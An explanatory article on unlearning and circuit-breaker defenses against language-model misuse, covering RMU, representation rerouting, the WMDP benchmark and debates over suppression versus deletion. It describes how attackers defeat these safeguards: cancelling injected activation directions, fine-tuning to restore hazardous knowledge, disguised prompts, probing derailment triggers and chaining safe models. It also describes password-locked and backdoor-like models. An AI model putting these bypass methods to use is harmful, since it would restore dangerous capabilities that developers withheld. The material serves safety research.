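# Interrupting Harmful Output or Deleting Harmful Knowledge: What a Defense Against Misuse of Language Models Needs

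## Suppressing a harmful capability and deleting it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, including scientific papers and computer code, and the trained models can answer some questions they shouldn't, such as questions about dangerous pathogens or breaking into computer networks. In this debate, misuse means a person using a model's help to cause serious harm. Harm that an AI system causes by acting on its own is a separate problem, and a defense against one may do little against the other.

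A developer who wants to prevent misuse can try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, or leave it in and train the model so that its internal processing breaks down whenever it starts to use that knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether the second approach protects as well as removal would.

### Weights, layers and activations

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023 used in many experiments on this subject, has about seven billion. The training program sets the weights by repeatedly giving the model a passage, comparing its prediction with the words that followed, and adjusting the weights slightly to make those words more likely. After training, the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

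When a user sends a text, the model splits it into short pieces called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of Zephyr's size, and each layer uses its own share of the weights to compute new lists from the old ones. The list a layer produces for a token is called an activation (mathematically, a vector). Activations are temporary, since the model computes new ones for every text, but they contain a good deal of information about the text's subject. Someone typing into a chat window can't see the weights or the activations.

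Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to make that assistant safer. It takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training, which helps attackers as well as developers. An attacker who can fine-tune a model may be able to undo the effects of the developer's fine-tuning.

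*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the point that no single weight in a model holds a particular fact the way a database row does. Nobody can cleanly find and remove one piece of information from a finished model. A developer can train a new model on data that never included it, but this is very expensive.

### Refusal, suppression and deletion

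Suppose a publisher complains that a chatbot gives away the plot of a detective novel, and the developer agrees to stop it. This is close to actual practice. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a standard test of forgetting that uses text from the Harry Potter books.

The easiest remedy is refusal training, the ordinary safety training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. When a user asks who the murderer is, the chatbot now replies that it cannot discuss the ending. But the weights still contain the plot and the ability to tell it. A user who disguises the question well enough may still get the name, and an input that achieves this is called a jailbreak.

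Alternatively, the developer could fine-tune the model so that its activations go off course and its output becomes useless as soon as the text turns to the novel. The chatbot then begins a sentence about the last chapter and trails off into repeated words. This failure is called derailment, and the learned condition that responds to the subject and sets it off is called the trigger. Derailment is a form of suppression, which means making a model fail to use knowledge that its weights still contain.

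Deletion means that the knowledge is not in the weights, because the developer removed it or never put it there, so no one can recover it from them. For the novel, this would mean training a new model without the book. The developer would also have to leave out the reviews, encyclopedia articles and school essays that retell the plot. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Spiderman. If a developer removes only the copyrighted pictures, photographs of people in costume remain in the data, but removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue discards far more than intended. Even after deletion, the model could still produce some of the same outputs. It might guess the murderer from the conventions of other detective stories, and it could discuss the ending if a user pasted the last chapter into the prompt.

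A suppressed model and one that lacks the knowledge can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because neither names the murderer. To distinguish them, researchers can try to recover the name without supplying it, by fine-tuning both models on other books by the same author. If one of them then starts to name the murderer correctly and consistently, its weights very probably already contained the name. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) counts unlearning as successful only if nobody can recover the information by fine-tuning, by probing the model's internals or by any other strategy. But if the new training text mentions the murderer, any model will learn the name from it, and *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) found that some published evaluations do add substantial new information of this kind.

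Unlearning is the common name for training meant to make a model forget something, whether or not the model does forget it. According to Bogen and colleagues, most unlearning methods for text- and image-generating models are suppression, a term they use broadly enough to include filters placed around a model. They say these methods have more in common with ordinary safety training than with removal.

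### What an attacker can reach

The strength of each of these defenses depends on how much of the model an attacker can access. Three levels of access matter to the dispute.

With prompt access, the attacker sends text to a model and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to each token. The model is closed-weight, meaning it runs on the developer's machines and outsiders can only query it. The attacker can therefore vary only the wording of the prompt, while the developer can add filters, keep records and close accounts.

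Some developers have gone further and let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, the interface by which customers' programs reach it. OpenAI had such a service in 2024. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer can then query the altered model without holding its weights. A malicious customer can use this to weaken the model's refusal training. But the developer can apply a safeguard after the customer's training and before deploying the altered model, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

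When an attacker holds a model's weights, the developer cannot notice the attack or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a thief might obtain the weights of a closed one. The attacker can then read the activations, edit the weights directly, remove filters and fine-tune as often as their budget allows. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard under these conditions.

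### The WMDP benchmark

Many of the experiments measure dangerous knowledge with a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Specialists wrote its 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000. *Distinguishable Deletion* counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

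The questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public list of questions about how to build weapons would help attackers. The specialists asked instead about neighboring knowledge, such as the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed any questions they judged too sensitive. To check that scores on the proxy track dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after they trained it to forget.

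They used their own training method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes a model's activations towards a fixed random vector when the text is hazardous. Yi-34B, a larger open model, answered 75.3% of the biology questions correctly before RMU and 30.7% after it. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

Blind guessing scores 25%, so a result near that level shows that the model, asked in this format, picks the right letter hardly more often than chance. Li and colleagues also infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. That inference is reasonable for a model nobody has tampered with, but much weaker for one trained to break down on exactly these subjects. The scoring program takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates likeliest, so it extracts an answer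 even when the activations are noise, and about a quarter of those answers will be correct. A model that has been trained to break down can therefore get the same score as one whose knowledge has been deleted.

A high score also does not prove that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on WMDP alone may give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning". The benchmark is still in use. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports WMDP results for Zephyr-7B, so part of the current evidence comes from a model far smaller and older than the ones people now worry about.

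### The exchange of July 2024

Li and colleagues argued that RMU goes beyond refusal because an unlearned model contains no hazardous knowledge to extract, even when a jailbreak succeeds. They offered two pieces of evidence besides the WMDP scores. First, they trained simple classifiers to read the right answers out of the model's activations. These did only slightly better than chance, so they concluded that RMU does not merely mask the information. Second, they ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which requires the weights but does not alter them. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on one high-end chip. This test covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

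Elsewhere in the same paper, Li and colleagues were more cautious, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. In an appendix, they reported that further fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the lost cybersecurity score. They treated this result as outside the scope of their problem, reasoning that the provider of a closed model can always apply unlearning last.

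On July 23, 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai posted an informal note on the forum LessWrong, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, after studying the internals of an RMU model for a few days. They found that hazardous text filled the model's activations with what they called junk. Cancelling the junk, which requires access to the model's internals, restored coherent answers and a good part of the lost WMDP score, but some of the knowledge remained out of reach.

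A co-author of the WMDP paper replied beneath the note that the paper had dealt mainly with attackers who fine-tune a closed model through an API and with a defender who acts after them. It was therefore useful, the co-author wrote, to see RMU tested against a wider range of attackers. The co-author was also no longer sure that RMU should count as unlearning, and thought that "circuit breaking" might describe it better. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) had introduced that term a month earlier for a related method that covers many sorts of harmful output.

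One of the note's authors replied that refusal works like a classifier in front of an intact capability, so an attacker who fools the classifier can use the capability, whereas unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the capability itself. The method that had seemed shallow compared with deletion therefore seemed deeper than refusal, and the thread ended with little disagreement about the measurements. A later comment added that the WMDP paper had already reported the weakness against attackers who have the model's weights. The discussion did not settle which attackers this sort of defense has to stop.

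Some people argue that a model that reliably breaks down when it starts to use dangerous knowledge protects against misuse as well as a model whose weights do not contain that knowledge, because gibberish is of no use to someone planning an attack. They have some evidence that the breakdown is hard to undo by prompting. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight methods across three model families using prompts and other tests. RMU was among the methods that held up, while simple changes to the prompt brought accuracy under a method called ELM back to 57.3%. Others disagree because an attacker may be able to train the model. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reversed the effects of several unlearning methods by training on a small amount of loosely related text. In one case, public medical articles were enough to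 get harmful output from a model that had supposedly unlearned how to produce it.

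## How a model is trained to derail its own harmful output

RMU and representation rerouting, the main circuit-breaker method, both fine-tune a model on two collections of text, one on which the model should fail and one of ordinary text on which it should behave as before. Both methods compare the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Ordinary training calculates the loss from the words the model predicts. RMU and rerouting instead calculate it from activations partway through the model, and the formula doesn't include the output words. The model produces gibberish as a side effect, because the remaining layers receive activations they cannot use.

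### The RMU loss

Before training starts, the program draws a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, as long as one of the model's activations, and scales the list to length 1. This vector, u, stays the same for the whole run. The developer also picks a number c, which sets the length of the target c·u. For each token of hazardous text, the program computes the squared distance between the new activation and the target:

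forget loss = ‖new activation − c·u‖²

For each token of harmless text, it computes the squared distance from the original model's activation:

retain loss = ‖new activation − original activation‖²

It averages each loss over the tokens, multiplies the retain loss by a weight α, and adds the two.

An activation in Zephyr-7B contains 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a token in a hazardous passage has the activation (3, 4), with c = 20 and u = (1, 0). The target is then (20, 0), and the forget loss before training is (3 − 20)² + (4 − 0)² = 289 + 16 = 305. Training changes the weights so that the activation moves towards (20, 0), where the loss is zero. The activation changes direction, and its length grows from 5 towards 20. If the same weight changes shift a harmless token's activation from (1, 2) to (2, 2), the retain loss rises from 0 to 1, and α determines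 how much this increase adds to the total loss.

Li and colleagues compute both losses at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. To suppress biology and cybersecurity in the same model, they alternate between the two subjects. They left chemistry out of the training because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

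Their hazardous biology text consists of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and their cybersecurity text comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The questions are not in the training data, so a fall in the WMDP score means the effect has spread beyond the training passages. For harmless text they use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also prepared harmless text closer to the two subjects, but RMU worked better with text unlike the hazardous material, since related text could reteach the model what it was supposed to lose. The drawback of this choice is that the model lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, though it kept its scores on college biology and college computer science.

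Even so, RMU was far more selective than the three older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B. The best of those lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 43.8%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by about seven points. RMU lowered the biology score to 31.2% and the MMLU score by one point.

### The rerouting loss

RMU sends all hazardous text to the same destination. According to *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, such a fixed target takes a lot of tuning and isn't necessary. The paper's preferred loss requires only that the new activation point in a direction unrelated to the old one. It uses the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

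rerouting loss = ReLU(cosine of the original and new activations)

ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. For the token with activation (3, 4), the cosine starts at 1 because the new model is still identical to the old one. If training moves the activation to (4, −3), the products of the matching entries are 12 and −12, which sum to zero, so the cosine and the loss are both 0. Without ReLU, training could lower the loss further by continuing towards (−3, −4), but that is only the original activation with its signs reversed, so it contains the same information.

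The two losses judge the same activations quite differently. With c = 20 and u = (1, 0), the values for this token are:

| New activation | RMU forget loss | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 305 | 1 |
| (4, −3) | 265 | 0 |
| (8, −6) | 180 | 0 |
| (20, 0) | 0 | 0.6 |

The rerouting loss does not depend on length, so it is the same for (8, −6) as for (4, −3). The 0.6 in the last row is an artifact of working in two dimensions, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given one. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that, for 4,096 dimensions, gives at least a 98.8% chance that the cosine lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The bound assumes that every direction is equally likely, which isn't quite true of RMU's u, since all its entries are positive. Still, in practice RMU turns the activation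 as well as lengthening it. Rerouted activations often become much longer too, although nothing in the loss favors this, so the two methods have more similar effects than their formulas suggest.

Rerouting also has a retain loss, the plain distance between old and new activations on harmless text. The balance between the two losses shifts during training. At step t out of T, the weights are:

rerouting weight = α(1 − t/2T)

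retain weight = α · t/2T

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps. The rerouting weight is about 9.97 at the first step, 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the retain weight rises from about 0.03 to 2.5 and then 5. The retain weight can start small because the model still matches the original and the retain loss is zero. As rerouting begins to disturb how the model processes harmless text, the growing retain weight limits the damage.

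The program computes the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices attached to layers 0 through 20. The run takes 20 minutes on one high-end chip.

For the harmful training examples, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored model write short requests and replies in many categories, and they discarded any that closely resembled the requests in their later tests. The harmless examples include ordinary conversations and some questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so its activations when it reads one may be those of a model about to refuse, and training on them could teach it to derail when it is about to refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from harmful examples and kept the harmful reply, which put the model in the state it would be in after its refusal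 had failed. They also added refusals to the harmless examples. The trained model should refuse first and derail only if the refusal fails.

### What the later layers do with a misdirected activation

Li and colleagues chose a long target vector because their experiments suggested that later layers struggle to process unusually large activations. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues derived how this should affect the model's answers. They assume that training has succeeded, so that every token of a hazardous text has the activation c·u plus a small random error. The later layers then receive nearly the same input whatever the text is about. In its final step, the model scores each word in its vocabulary and usually picks one of the highest. Under this assumption, the scores are the sum of a constant part from c·u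 and a random part from the error. Neither part depends on the question, so the answer is wrong or meaningless.

To check this, they gave 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to the original and RMU versions of Zephyr-7B and recorded the highest word score at each of 30 steps. The RMU model's scores clustered around a lower value, which they interpreted as low confidence. This agrees with the prediction, but it does not show that the error is pure noise. In the two-dimensional example, an activation of (20, 4) lowers the forget loss from 305 to 16 but keeps the second number of the original. In thousands of dimensions, much information could survive beside one very large component.

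The target also has to be long enough for the layer. Dang and colleagues fixed c at 6.5 and applied RMU to each layer in turn, from the third to the last. It worked up to about layer 10 and failed from layer 11 on. The hazardous activations in the early layers were shorter than c and grew towards it, but those in the later layers were already longer, and training did not change their length. In the two-dimensional example, setting c = 4 would cause the same problem, because the target would be shorter than (3, 4). Later layers are also less sensitive to a disturbance of a given size.

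This may be why RMU's loss failed to converge when Zou and colleagues tried it on Llama-3, since they work at layers 10 and 20. But it did converge on Mistral-7B, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target a fixed multiple of the original activation's length. In their tests at layer 7, it lowered the biology score from RMU's 28.8% to 23.7%, and MMLU from 56.8% to 55.0%.

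Their analysis also helps to explain why the jailbreak search that Li and colleagues ran on Yi-34B failed. Such a search estimates how replacing each token of the prompt would change the output. When the activation is close to c·u whatever the prompt, those estimates are close to zero and don't show which replacements would help. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no successful prompt exists.

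Rerouting does not move the activations for hazardous text toward a common point, so this calculation does not directly apply to it. Zou and colleagues instead looked at the activations of rerouted models. They gave Llama-3 the opening of a reply that complied with a harmful request. Before the model had produced any words of its own, its activations from layer 10 on had diverged sharply from the original model's, while those at layer 5 had hardly changed. In another example, on Mistral-7B, a key word appeared in disguised form, and the derailment began only after the model had started writing, though before it had revealed anything harmful. This timing matters for misuse because a user can still read whatever the model writes before it derails.

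### A trigger that nobody wrote

Both methods train one set of weights to disturb the model's activations on hazardous text and preserve them on a second collection of text. The weights can do both only if they respond to some difference between the two collections, so the model learns to recognize hazardous text without being given a rule for it. The developer chooses the examples, but training strengthens whatever differences between them are available in the early layers, and these become the trigger.

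With RMU, the model has to distinguish research papers and code from Wikipedia articles. These differ in vocabulary and style as well as subject matter, and the damage to introductory virology is consistent with a trigger broader than Li and colleagues intended. For rerouting, Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm. Each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to the others better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

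Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare the result to a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by slipping altered examples into a model's training data. The model then behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, which makes it produce an output the attacker chose. In RMU, the hazardous passages correspond to the altered examples, the words typical of those passages to the pattern, and c·u to the chosen output. The retain loss works as a partial defense because it trains the model to behave normally on everything else.

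The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Someone planting a backdoor usually designs the pattern and inserts it into the text. RMU inserts nothing, so the pattern is whatever the model learns to recognize in the training passages. RMU also gives the model a tendency to fail rather than a malicious ability.

If the backdoor reading is right, a single word from the hazardous collection should disturb the model even in a harmless question. Dang and colleagues tested this by replacing one of the wrong answers in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the hazardous biology text. A person would rule that answer out. They report that accuracy under RMU fell by 19.0% compared with the original model, and that larger values of c made the problem worse. Methods that train on the model's outputs did worse, with an average reduction of 43.3%, so this weakness isn't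 peculiar to RMU. Adding a little random noise to the harmless activations during training recovered about a third of RMU's lost accuracy and left its WMDP score roughly the same.

The experiment shows that the trigger responds to vocabulary, regardless of the user's intent. Students and virologists who use the same terms as an attacker would therefore get worse answers. Dang and colleagues also conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. The false alarms alone do not establish this, because a developer could train the same trigger into a model that never had the knowledge.

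Zou and colleagues also compared rerouting with classifiers that they trained on the same data to read the model's activations. A classifier checked every token of the reply, and when it flagged one, the system stopped and showed a refusal. They set the thresholds so that the classifiers interrupted harmless conversations about as often as the rerouted model did. Across five tests, four of them attacks, harmful requests to Mistral-7B succeeded on average 14.3% of the time against the better classifier and 11.2% against rerouting. On Llama-3, the averages were 6.8% and 3.1%. The attacks did not target the classifier, so its results are probably too favorable.

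The small gap suggests that much of the protection comes from recognizing harmful activations throughout the reply, which both systems do. With a separate classifier, the developer can change the threshold and record each alarm. Changing the threshold of a trigger inside the weights requires retraining, although Zou and colleagues point out that a detector could identify the derailment and end the reply with a clear message. The trigger has the advantage of being included in every copy of the weights, while anyone running the model on their own machine can leave out a separate classifier.

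### Changing what follows the trigger

If derailment is a separate part, a developer should be able to replace it and keep the suppression. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues tried this. They kept the two-part training but added a vector to the original activation instead of replacing it with a random target, as RMU does. For some models the vector was random. For others it was associated with an idea such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, and they found it by training a simple classifier to tell two sets of prompts apart.

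Zephyr-7B started with an average WMDP score of 54.4% on biology and cybersecurity. The random vector reduced this to 25.6%, the truthfulness vector to 28.2%, and the sentiment vector to 26.5%. On a test of common misconceptions, in which the model picks the one true answer, the truthfulness version scored 44.9%, compared with 39.0% for the original model and 38.4% for the random version. The sentiment vector, which pushed the model towards positive sentiment, had an even larger effect on a standard sentiment test, where the share of negative statements correctly labeled as negative fell from 82.5% to 43.9%.

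So a developer can choose the direction of the push and still keep the low WMDP score, and incoherence is only one possible result. Zou and colleagues had suggested pushing harmful activations towards a refusal instead, and Dang and colleagues list refusal among the behaviors they could control. But the experiments also show that the training changes the model's behavior well outside the hazardous subjects. Neither the questions about misconceptions nor the sentiment test contains hazardous text, so the scores on those tests would hardly have moved if only hazardous text triggered the push.

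The pushes have to share a common direction throughout training. Dang and colleagues argue that with a new random vector at every step, successive pushes would be nearly at right angles to one another, and the activations would stay aligned with the original model's. Zou and colleagues trained successfully with a new random vector at each step as long as its entries were positive. Training failed only when the entries were centered on zero. The two findings are compatible because vectors with only positive entries point in similar directions. If the entries are uniform between 0 and 1, two such vectors have an expected cosine of about 0.75, so successive pushes add up, while those centered on zero cancel out.

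### Removing the derailment

An attacker can try to defeat either the trigger or the derailment, since they are separate parts. Disguising a prompt is an attack on the trigger. Arditi and Chughtai dealt with the derailment in their 2024 note. They compared the activations of Zephyr-7B and the RMU version released by Li and colleagues on a handful of hazardous prompts. The activations matched closely in the early layers, then diverged abruptly at the input to layer 8, which is the output of layer 7, where RMU had applied its loss. The length of the activations also jumped there.

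They estimated the injected direction using the original model and cancelled it without further training. This moved the activations most of the way back to the original ones, and the model recovered about 71% of its lost score on WMDP biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Applied to the scores that Li and colleagues published for Zephyr-7B, the same recovery would raise biology from 31% to about 54%, compared with 64% for the original model, and cybersecurity from 28% to about 35%, compared with 44%.

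Most of the biology knowledge was therefore still in the weights and usable. This isn't surprising, since RMU changes only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. The small error that Dang, Pham and colleagues treat as noise must also contain much of the original information, because cancelling one direction brought back correct answers.

The part that did not come back is harder to interpret. The repaired model was fluent but did not always agree with the original. In one published example, it denied a fact that the original model had stated. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU repurposes some of the model's neurons, the many small units in each layer that respond to patterns in the activation and add something to it. RMU's training code changes what these neurons add but not what they respond to. Neurons that used to add useful information about hazardous subjects may now add junk instead. Cancelling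 the junk would not restore that information, because training has overwritten it. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary experiments to test this were inconclusive.

If they are right, RMU does destroy some information, in three layers and more or less by accident. But the repair could also explain the missing points. The estimated direction was an average over a set of prompts, so some of the junk may have remained. Cancelling a direction also removes anything useful that the original model stored along it. If the repair is the cause, 71% and 45% understate how much knowledge was left. Li and colleagues found that further training restored the cybersecurity score, which also suggests that more knowledge was left, unless the training taught the model something new.

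## The argument that a reliable trigger is enough

The case for interruption starts from the observation that gibberish is of no use to an attacker. Several researchers have contributed parts of the argument, which needs four premises:

1. Misuse does harm only through what the user receives from the model.
2. If the model's processing derails whenever it is producing harmful content, the user receives nothing usable.
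3. The trigger responds to the harmful content itself, whatever prompt led to it.
4. The user cannot alter the model, or the developer applies the defense after any alteration.

If all four are true, the knowledge left in the weights makes no difference to that user.

### Support for the premises

Even researchers who doubt the conclusion tend to accept some form of premise 1. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) define misuse entirely by outputs, without mentioning weights. Their attacker sends prompts to one or more models in turn and can base each prompt on all the earlier replies. The attacker has a fixed number of turns and wins by obtaining an output that serves the malicious purpose.

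If a model can operate software, its actions count as outputs too. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* includes a test with 100 requests for harmful actions. When the testers forced the model to begin its reply by naming a tool, rerouting lowered the rate of harmful actions by more than 80%.

Premise 2 relies on the fact that a model writes one token at a time. Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker has to keep control throughout the process, so every step gives the defense another chance. Suppose a harmful reply takes 100 tokens and each token has a 5% chance of triggering the derailment, independently of the others. The model would then complete 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of such replies. Assuming independence favors the defense, because a disguise that works for one sentence will probably work for the next. A murderer's name may take only two tokens, and on the same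 assumptions the model would reveal it about 90% of the time. The premise is therefore more plausible for long procedures than for short secrets. An attacker might also collect fragments over several conversations, and Zou and colleagues limit their conclusions to single-turn conversations.

In support of premise 3, Zou and colleagues call their method "attack-agnostic". Endless prompts might bring out a harmful reply, but they think a developer can define the set of harmful outputs and cover that instead. They describe the internal representation behind such an output as "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A trigger tied to that representation would therefore also work against prompts nobody has invented yet.

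The contrast between refusal and interference with generation, from the discussion under *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, supports the premise in a similar way, though its author offered it only as a personal way of thinking about the terms. The contrast is real, but it is partly a difference in where the two defenses act. Like refusal, a trigger has to classify, and an attacker may be able to fool it. Its advantage is that it responds to the model's activations during the reply, when a disguised request may no longer look innocent. Whether those activations are independent of the attack has to be tested. The trigger learned from a limited set of examples, and the same instructions in plain English, a rare language or code might produce rather different activations. In their own tests, Zou and colleagues reduced compliance with harmful requests by about 90% on Llama-3, but some attacks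 still worked.

Premise 4 matches the setting of the WMDP paper, where the provider of a closed model applies the defense last. The premise also appears in a later exchange about a different problem. In June 2025, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) posted *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on unlearning methods. One of their aims was to remove unwanted tendencies from a model before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked why ordinary refusal training would not be enough if the aim was only good behavior. Sondej replied that robustly suppressing the behavior "would indeed be enough", but that modifying the model was likely to disrupt the refusal mechanism, so he would feel safer if the bad material were gone from the weights.

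The concession is therefore Sondej's, and it concerns a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to make threats. It supports the argument about dangerous knowledge only by analogy. Premise 4 could also fail without an attacker. In the case Sondej was discussing, the developer modifies the model, and this later training may weaken the safeguard. A company that continues to train a derailing model would have to reapply the defense, or at least retest it, before every release.

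### Two models with the same answers

A thought experiment can show which part of the argument follows from logic and which part depends on evidence. In it, two closed models give the same answer to every possible prompt, but model A has the dangerous knowledge in its weights and model B does not. Because models choose their words partly at random, "the same answer" means that every possible reply has the same probability from both models. Anything else the service returns, such as token probabilities, is also the same.

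A and B are, by construction, equally safe against an attacker who can only write prompts. The proof uses the definition of misuse from Jones and colleagues. The attacker chooses the first prompt before seeing any reply, so it is the same for both models, and so is the range of replies. The second prompt depends only on the first prompt and its reply, so it is also the same, and the same reasoning applies to every later turn. The attacker may also consult other models and spend months on the task, but those resources are the same in both cases.

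The two models may also be equally dangerous, because the proof is only a comparison and doesn't establish that either is harmless. But it does mean that someone who prefers deletion for a closed model needs a reason other than the presence of knowledge in the weights. For example, the trigger might sometimes miss, making A's answers to some prompts more harmful than B's, or someone might get more than prompt access.

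With access to the weights, identical answers no longer guarantee equal safety. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, construct two models with identical outputs that differ in how much of a forbidden capability they gain from one step of further training. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength with which a model names the murderer is the product of two weights, a and b. One model has a = 0 and b = 10, and the other has a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both strengths are zero, so no prompt distinguishes the models. Now someone trains each model to raise its strength to 1. The standard training rule changes a in proportion to b, and a step size of 0.01 gives:

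| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength before training | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a after one step | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| Strength after one step | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |

The first model names the murderer after a single step, while the second has hardly changed. Tests that use only prompts cannot reveal this difference, however many prompts they include. Premise 4 is therefore essential to the argument. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples can also bring back most of the hazardous capabilities of a real model trained with RMU.

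Real derailing models also differ from models A and B in that a user can tell when a question has set off the trigger. A model that lacks a fact will usually guess, giving a fluent reply that may be wrong, whereas a derailed model produces gibberish. This is a minor weakness for most purposes, but it can matter when the secret is short. If a model derailed only when it was about to confirm the true murderer in the detective novel, a reader could suggest the suspects one at a time and identify the murderer by seeing which name caused the derailment.

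So premise 3 can hold so well that it hurts the defender. A trigger that responds to the whole subject avoids this leak because it derails the output for every suspect, but it also derails answers to harmless questions about the book. A polite refusal in place of the gibberish would reveal just as much if it appeared for only one suspect.

### A model that remembers when given a password

Roger has described a hypothetical case that lies between the two models. A developer trains a model to behave as if it had forgotten some hazardous information unless the prompt contains a password. The model outputs all of the information when given the password, but nobody can extract it otherwise, even by examining or retraining the weights.

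Roger raised the case as a problem for measuring leftover knowledge. He had proposed a fine-tuning test, much like the one for the detective novel. If a developer made the password model resist this training, the test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge was gone. He didn't expect this to happen, because he thought an attacker with full access and decent resources could always overcome such resistance.

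The password model and a model without the knowledge do not answer every prompt identically, so the proof about A and B does not strictly apply. In practice, this difference may hardly matter, because there are about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ passwords of twelve random lowercase letters, and someone trying a million a second would need about 3,000 years to go through them all. Suppression can therefore work even if some prompt unlocks the knowledge, provided that prompt is hard enough to find.

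Gaps in a trained trigger are probably much easier to find than a good password. A random password is unrelated to the subject, and a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one. Gaps in a trigger depend on which examples the developer used, so an attacker can make educated guesses about what those examples left out. A prompt that almost works may also produce half an answer and show the attacker how to continue. The password model shows how good suppression could be in principle, but nothing about how RMU or rerouting is trained gives reason to expect their gaps to be as well hidden.

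Someone has to know even an unguessable password in order to use it, so an employee could leak it or a thief could steal it. A model without the knowledge has no such secret. The developer might accept that risk so that vetted researchers can get information they need, which deletion would deny to everyone. Roger's version also removes the need for premise 4, since it keeps the knowledge hidden from people who hold the weights. This suggests that knowledge in the weights is dangerous only if someone can recover it. Keeping it there is a problem for current methods because people with the right access can often recover it.

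### Harm assembled from harmless answers

The argument has a weak point even if the trigger never fails. Under premise 2, the user receives nothing usable when the model derails on harmful content. But a user may be able to do harm with content that is not itself harmful, and the second half of the training in both RMU and rerouting trains the model not to derail on such content.

Jones and colleagues tested this with pairs of models. The attacker combines a strong, well-guarded model, to which they need only prompt access, with a weaker model that is less likely to refuse. The strong model does harmless parts of the work and the weaker one does the rest, so the attacker doesn't have to jailbreak the strong model. The attack takes a handful of queries per task.

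In the main experiment, the attacker wanted working computer code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, produced none alone, and Llama 2 70B, the weak model, succeeded in at most 3.3% of 300 cases. Together they succeeded in 43%. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, a more compliant weak model, which succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with help. On a set of 130 hacking tasks, the best single model succeeded on 11% and the best pair on 22%.

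These figures are limited because another language model judged whether the code worked, and a language model also wrote the tasks. Jones and colleagues also didn't try exhaustively to jailbreak the strong models, and jailbreaking might have been a more effective way to misuse them. Still, the effect doesn't depend on any flaw in the strong model's safeguards. They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model, one that never produces a malicious output, can enable misuse.

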